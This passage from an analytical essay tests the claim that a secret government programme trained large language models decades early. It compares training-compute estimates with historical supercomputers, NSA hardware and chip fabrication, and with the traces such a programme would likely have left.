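The calculation covers one person's learning but not how the brain came to be good at learning. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI systems, he cites an estimate that training takes several hundred million times as much computing as a year of use. Today's methods may therefore be very wasteful, but people also have an advantage over a new network, because evolution shaped the layout of the brain, the rules by which its connections change, and the drives that direct a child's attention.

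Yudkowsky, quoting from memory, discusses an estimate that all the brains that led up to modern humans performed about 10⁴³ operations. A similar calculation in Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵. Even the lower figure would have taken all the general-purpose computers of 2007 several million times the age of the universe to match.

Programmers would not have to repeat evolution's computation, because evolution searches blindly and they can reason about what to try next. According to Yudkowsky, as people learn more, the requirement falls from the computing evolution used towards the computing a single brain uses. He says that training by gradual correction of errors, the method behind today's networks, has already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude. A programme that trained its learner with 10²² FLOP in 2005 would have had to reach the single-brain end of that range, with as much knowledge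 of learning as evolution had built into the brain.

People still disagree about how much knowledge that is. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with how people learn. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the essential parts by trial and error. But a method that is short to describe can still be very hard to find. The transformer takes only a few pages to describe, yet it appeared 31 years after researchers began in earnest to train networks with several layers.

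Trial and error takes computing too. Suppose a team in 2005 needed 100 attempts and could tell whether each one was working once the learner reached the level of a two-year-old. If matching the brain requires 10¹³ FLOP/s, one attempt would need 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and all 100 would take BlueGene/L seven years at its Linpack speed. If matching the brain requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they would take seven centuries. Smaller tests would need less computing, but a method that works in a small test may fail in a large network, as Coates and colleagues found.

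### Why early ideas waited

Those who think hardware matters most can argue that many of the main ideas went unused for a long time. Shannon's 1948 paper on predicting text also introduced entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind a modern language model's loss. MIT FutureTech notes that forty years passed before IBM began work on Candide, a translation program based on word statistics. Candide learned from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, one of the few digital texts large enough to train it.

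Neural networks have a similar history. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates networks with several layers to 1967, ten years after the perceptron, and modern deep learning to about 2010. Several people independently discovered versions of backpropagation, the method of passing errors back through the layers. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published one in 1970, but the method came into general use for neural networks only in the mid-1980s. Hardware cannot fully explain that delay, because the computers of 1970 could have run small networks trained with backpropagation.

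Moravec attributed the slow progress of AI to the weak computers its researchers had. He plotted the power of the machines used in AI and robotics and found that it stayed at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions a second, from 1960 to 1990. He estimated that this is less than an insect needs. Over those thirty years the price of such a computer fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand, but the field used the savings to buy more machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. At 1 MIPS, even if every instruction had done one useful operation, training the digit reader of 1989 would have taken 17 hours and training AlexNet about 16,000 years.

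Computer chess was the main exception on Moravec's chart. Because it was prestigious, large companies lent their best machines and researchers built special hardware, and it advanced much faster than the rest of AI. This fits Moravec's view, which Carlsmith quotes, that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". The claimed secret programme could have been another exception. The fastest supercomputers of 1990 could do more than a billion operations a second, so an agency that gave one to its AI researchers would have had a thousand times the computing power usual in AI research, but still far less than AlexNet needed.

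In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a general pattern in such cases. He argued that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition first tried to build in human knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but that general methods of search and learning then overtook this approach by using more computation. McCarthy had looked at the same chess programs and concluded that their designers lacked understanding.

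The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's lesson depends on computing getting cheaper every year, which makes waiting for a faster machine more productive than looking for a cleverer program. An efficient program could exist, as McCarthy believed, but take so long to find that faster hardware makes it unnecessary first. Most of the ideas that replaced hand-written knowledge also bring their largest gains on large machines, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so a group with slow computers would have had trouble recognizing their value.

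The computing used to train the transformer gives an idea of how hard it would have been to test such a design on older machines. The larger version that Google's researchers introduced in 2017 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or three and a half days on eight P100 chips. At a quarter of its peak speed, BlueGene/L could have run the same test in about three days. ASCI Red would have needed more than a year and a half, and its owners would have had to choose this design over all the others they could have tested in that time.

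## Archives: what governments and secret programmes had

Secret agencies have sometimes had important ideas years before anyone published them. Two cases from cryptography are the best support for the secret-programme claim.

### Ideas that stayed secret

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps the only key for unlocking them private. American academics published the general idea, public-key cryptography, in 1976 and a method almost the same as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997.

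The other idea is differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference spreads. Israeli researchers published it in 1990, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about it at least 16 years earlier. IBM engineers had found it by 1974 while designing a cipher that became an American standard, and learned that the NSA already knew about it. IBM agreed to keep the technique secret, and one of the designers confirmed the story in 1994.

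A few people made these discoveries without special machines. Cocks is said to have worked out his method in one evening, and his colleagues could check it by following the mathematics. As far as outsiders know, GCHQ never used it, partly because it needed too much computing for the machines of the day. Having the idea first did not put GCHQ ahead in hardware. Nobody could have checked a design like the transformer on paper, because its advantage appears only in training runs.

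### Secret computers

Britain also had a secret computer, Colossus, which Post Office engineers built for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. It began work early in 1944, two years before the US Army showed ENIAC to the public. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, but its lead lasted only about two years because others were soon building better machines in the open.

The strongest claim of a lasting hardware lead comes from the NSA. In *NSA's Key Role in Major Developments in Computer Science*, an in-house history declassified in 2011, the agency writes that its computers "almost always were well in advance" of equipment anywhere else. By 1968 the agency had more than 100 computers, covering five acres.

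The best example is HARVEST, which IBM built for the agency and which ran from 1962 to 1976. The agency rated it 50 to 200 times as powerful as the best commercial machine, depending on the task. With computing per dollar growing by 55 per cent a year, other buyers would have needed nine to twelve years to catch up. But this speed came from circuits that compared and counted characters as text streamed past. HARVEST's ordinary arithmetic ran on Stretch, a computer that IBM also sold to others. According to the in-house history, HARVEST cost more and ran more slowly than planned, and was very difficult to use.

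From the mid-1960s the NSA also bought commercial computers and wrote its own software for them. In 1983 it received the first Cray X-MP delivered to a customer, which was soon upgraded. The NSA museum page *Computer Development* (2021) calls the upgraded machine arguably the most powerful computer in the world at the time. It performed 420 million operations a second, and at that speed training GPT-2 would have taken 75,000 years.

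### FROSTBURG and the public list

In the 1990s the NSA used a computer it called FROSTBURG, a commercial CM-5 from the American company Thinking Machines that cost $25 million. The in-house history gives its speed as 65 billion calculations a second. TOP500 lists a CM-5 with 512 processors under the agency's name, with a peak speed of 65.5 billion FLOP/s and a Linpack speed of 30.4 billion. This is almost certainly the same machine. It ranked fourth in the world in June 1993 and 83rd four years later. The leader in June 1993 was a CM-5 at Los Alamos with twice as many processors and a Linpack speed of 59.7 billion FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*.

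For each of three lists, the table compares the fastest machine overall with the fastest one listed under the NSA's name or as classified. Training times assume machines run at a quarter of their peak speed.

| List | Leader's peak, FLOP/s | NSA or classified machine's peak, FLOP/s | Time to train GPT-2 on the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1,900 years |
| June 1998 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹² | 98 years |
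| November 2005 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6.8 × 10¹² | 19 years |

On the TOP500 list of June 1998, the nine fastest machines marked "Government" and "Classified" had a combined peak of 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, nearly twice ASCI Red's. Together they would have needed 37 years to train GPT-2. By 2005 the classified machines on the list were so far behind the leader that the agencies had probably stopped submitting their best ones.

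Outsiders also tried to estimate the computing power that the agency did not report. May (1994), in *NSA and CSS Computer Resources*, passed on a list by Gunter Ahrendt of the University of Western Australia, who rated computing sites in multiples of a one-processor Cray Y-MP. NSA headquarters ranked second at 196, behind a Japanese aerospace laboratory at 381. Another NSA site, in Dallas, was rated at 142, so the two NSA sites together had less computing power than the Japanese laboratory.

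Ahrendt's list also includes a machine that the NSA expected at the end of 1996, with a guessed rating of 7,407. By the list's conversion, that is about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, eleven times ASCI Red's peak. No machine on the TOP500 list passed that speed until 2002. If the agency received this machine and the guess was right, it was five or six years ahead of the public record, but training GPT-2 would still have taken six and a half years. The guess may be far too high for neural networks, because the machine's name suggests two million very simple processors. The TOP500 list has no similar NSA machine, but entry is voluntary.

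### The chip plant at Fort Meade

The NSA had its own chip factory at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995) explains that the agency wanted small numbers of classified chips, and the firms able to make them did not want to accept its security rules and delivery schedules. The Pentagon released this audit in 2024 with many passages blacked out. Construction ran from 1986 to 1990 and cost about $125 million, including equipment. The plant became fully operational in January 1991, using equipment and manufacturing technology from the commercial chipmaker National Semiconductor.

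Rhea's late-1990s article *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* gives the plant's processes. The commercial figures in the table are approximate.

| Date | Finest process at the NSA plant | Commercial leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1,000 nm | 800 nm |
| Late 1990s | 500 nm | 250 nm |
| July 2000 | 220 nm (planned) | 180 nm |

The plant was about one generation behind when it opened and two behind by the late 1990s. The NSA described its approach as "low risk leverage on industrial microelectronic technology".

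An older process could still have made useful chips. According to Rhea, the plant typically started 1,000 wafers a month, and about 15 per cent of its large chips worked. At 500 nm, the hypothetical 1995 matrix chip described earlier would have had half as many arithmetic units, so training GPT-2 in a year would have taken about 9,000 chips. With roughly ten good chips per wafer, the plant could have made them in a month. Training GPT-3 in a year would have taken three million chips, or 25 years of the plant's output.

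The plant's capacity therefore does not rule out a secret GPT-2 in the late 1990s, but how the NSA used it makes one less likely. The auditors found the plant was not fully used, and by the time of Rhea's article the agency was looking for other government customers at trade conferences.

The government later relied on commercial fabs. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes the Trusted Foundry Program, which the Pentagon and the NSA set up in 2004. IBM received a ten-year contract as the Pentagon's only supplier of secure chip manufacturing. When GlobalFoundries took over IBM's fabs, it also took over the contract, although its main investor was the government of the United Arab Emirates. GlobalFoundries gave up leading-edge manufacturing in 2018, so the Pentagon lost its guaranteed access to chips finer than 12 nm.

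### A shrinking share of the market

The military had the most influence over chipmakers in the early 1960s. American Affairs notes that the Pentagon and NASA were almost the only customers for integrated circuits in the first four years of production, and that the Air Force largely paid for Texas Instruments' first leading-edge factory. The NSA helped fund early work on the type of transistor that later became standard.

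The economist John Tilton estimated that the American military bought all of the country's integrated circuits in 1962, 72 per cent by value in 1965 and 37 per cent in 1968. Its share was roughly 10 per cent by the late 1970s and 1 to 2 per cent in the 2000s. One per cent of the world chip market in 2000 was still about $2 billion, but that was too small a share to steer the industry.

The Pentagon tried to regain the lead in the 1980s with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, the largest government-funded chip research effort of the decade. The programme was supposed to produce circuits far better than those then in laboratories, but Blessing writes that it brought no major advances. DARPA had more success when it funded universities. In 1996 it began funding the openly published research that led to FinFETs, or transistors with fins.

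### The best-funded open programmes

Japan and the United States also openly spent large sums on AI. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, describes the Fifth Generation project, which Japan announced in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It cost the government roughly $400 million. The planners wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, and they estimated that each inference would take 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions. The final machines reached the lower end of the target range, but ordinary workstations had improved so much by then that few people wanted special hardware for logic. The programs relied on rules written by people, so faster machines did not enable them to learn.

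DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Planners estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million. In 1987 the vehicle followed a road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but it handled shadows and changes in light poorly, and DARPA soon ended the work. Even a computer that met the top target of 100 billion instructions a second would have needed more than 300 years to train GPT-2.

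The programme did more for hardware. Gilliam describes DARPA's long investment in parallel computers, including the Connection Machines built by the young company Thinking Machines. FROSTBURG, the NSA's best-known secret computer of the 1990s, was a later Connection Machine, so it came out of a public DARPA programme. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994, even though the NSA was a customer.

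People with access to secrets do not seem to have expected rapid success. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked for British codebreakers during the war and for GCHQ until 1959, guessed in 1962 that a machine would set off an explosion in science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the public failures were a cover for a secret programme, or that a better group was working elsewhere, because Good may have known little about later secret work.

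Governments also cut funding in areas where a secret success would have been most useful to them. In 1966 a committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text was still far off, and the American government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. The CIA, which needed translations of Russian, was one of the committee's sponsors.

### What a hidden programme would have needed

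The table uses the cost reconstructions for 1997 to show what a secret programme would have needed to train GPT-2 or GPT-3 within a year.

| Need | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 640,000 | 200 million | Intel's production and sales figures |
| Money for machines | $3.9 billion | $1.2 trillion | budgets, audits and suppliers' accounts |
| Power | 60 megawatts | 18 gigawatts | substations, cooling plants and utility records |
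| Text | 7 billion words | 225 billion words | archive licences, contracts for typing |

The American government has disclosed that it spent $26.6 billion on all its intelligence work in 1997. The machines for GPT-2 would have cost about 15 per cent of that amount, and the machines for GPT-3 about 45 times that amount.

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of lead in chipmaking would have cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.8 (twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed). A programme would have needed a lead of about four generations to train GPT-2 on a machine the size of ASCI Red, and nearly ten, or roughly twenty years of manufacturing progress, to train GPT-3. It would also have needed its own versions of the lithography machines, masks and photoresists that thousands of companies developed for the open market. Orders to those companies, patents and the engineers' later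 careers would have left traces.

Several of these traces have revealed secrets. In its report on the world's largest computing sites, TOP500's *National Security Agency, Fort Meade, Maryland* (1996) infers that the NSA had the largest Cray T3D ever built. Benchmark results from a machine with 1,024 processors had been published before it went to a "classified" site. In 2006 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA was the local electricity company's largest customer and was so short of power that it could not install some new equipment. The agency itself announced a new supercomputing centre in *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013).

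People in secret programmes also leave traces, even when they say nothing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Whitfield Diffie, who had helped to invent public-key cryptography and published the idea, heard rumours of GCHQ's earlier work and visited Ellis in 1982, fifteen years before the official disclosure. A secret neural-network programme would probably have hired some of the few people who understood the subject, and their colleagues might have noticed.

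Text is the weakest of these traces because collecting other people's messages is an intelligence agency's job. According to the NSA's in-house history, the agency received 37 tons of intercepts every month in the mid-1950s. Much of this was in cipher, and none was in a form a modern computer could read. By the 1990s, though, the agency could have gathered a great deal of digital text without asking any publisher.

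### How much silence proves

Declassified archives are incomplete, because agencies choose what to release and black out what they still want to hide. The audit of the Fort Meade plant took 29 years to appear, although the NSA had been advertising the plant in the 1990s. A missing document therefore proves little unless the programme would probably have left other traces. The effect on the odds is simple to calculate if a world without the programme would also show no trace:

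new odds = old odds × chance that a real programme would leave no visible trace

Suppose a group in 2005 trained GPT-2 on a machine like BlueGene/L, which an agency could hide in an existing building. If such a group had a 70 per cent chance of staying unnoticed until now, the lack of evidence lowers the odds that it existed by only 30 per cent. A programme that bought 200 million processors in 1997 might have had a one in ten thousand chance of staying unnoticed, so the same lack of evidence lowers the odds that it existed by a factor of ten thousand. These chances are guesses, but no reasonable guess would make the two cases similar.

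Leaks are a useful check on what a secret agency had, because the agency does not choose what they reveal. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden took from the NSA in 2013 described a $79.7 million research programme that included work on a quantum computer. The *Washington Post* concluded from the documents that the agency was no closer to building one than university laboratories. Other documents described systems that turned recorded phone calls into rough, searchable text. This was useful AI, and more than the public knew the agency had, but it was far from a general language model. Snowden could reach only some of the agency's files, so the leak might not have included a more closely guarded programme.

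### A lead of years and a lead of decades

These records cannot exclude a secret lead of a year or two. Agencies have bought the best commercial machines early, and private companies routinely have models that the public has not seen. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing it. An agency with a good team and a few thousand graphics chips could have been ahead of published work for a while in the 2010s, and the records would probably look the same.

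A lead of five to ten years is harder to judge. HARVEST had such a lead in codebreaking, and a group that wanted to train GPT-2 on a machine like BlueGene/L would mainly have lacked the methods.

To stay decades ahead, a secret programme would have needed better chips and better ideas, and would have had to keep improving both while the open industry spent far more. The Pentagon's purchases do not fit with such a lead in chips. In 2023 it signed another ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries for chips at 12 nm and larger, and in 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion to secure a supply of more advanced ones.
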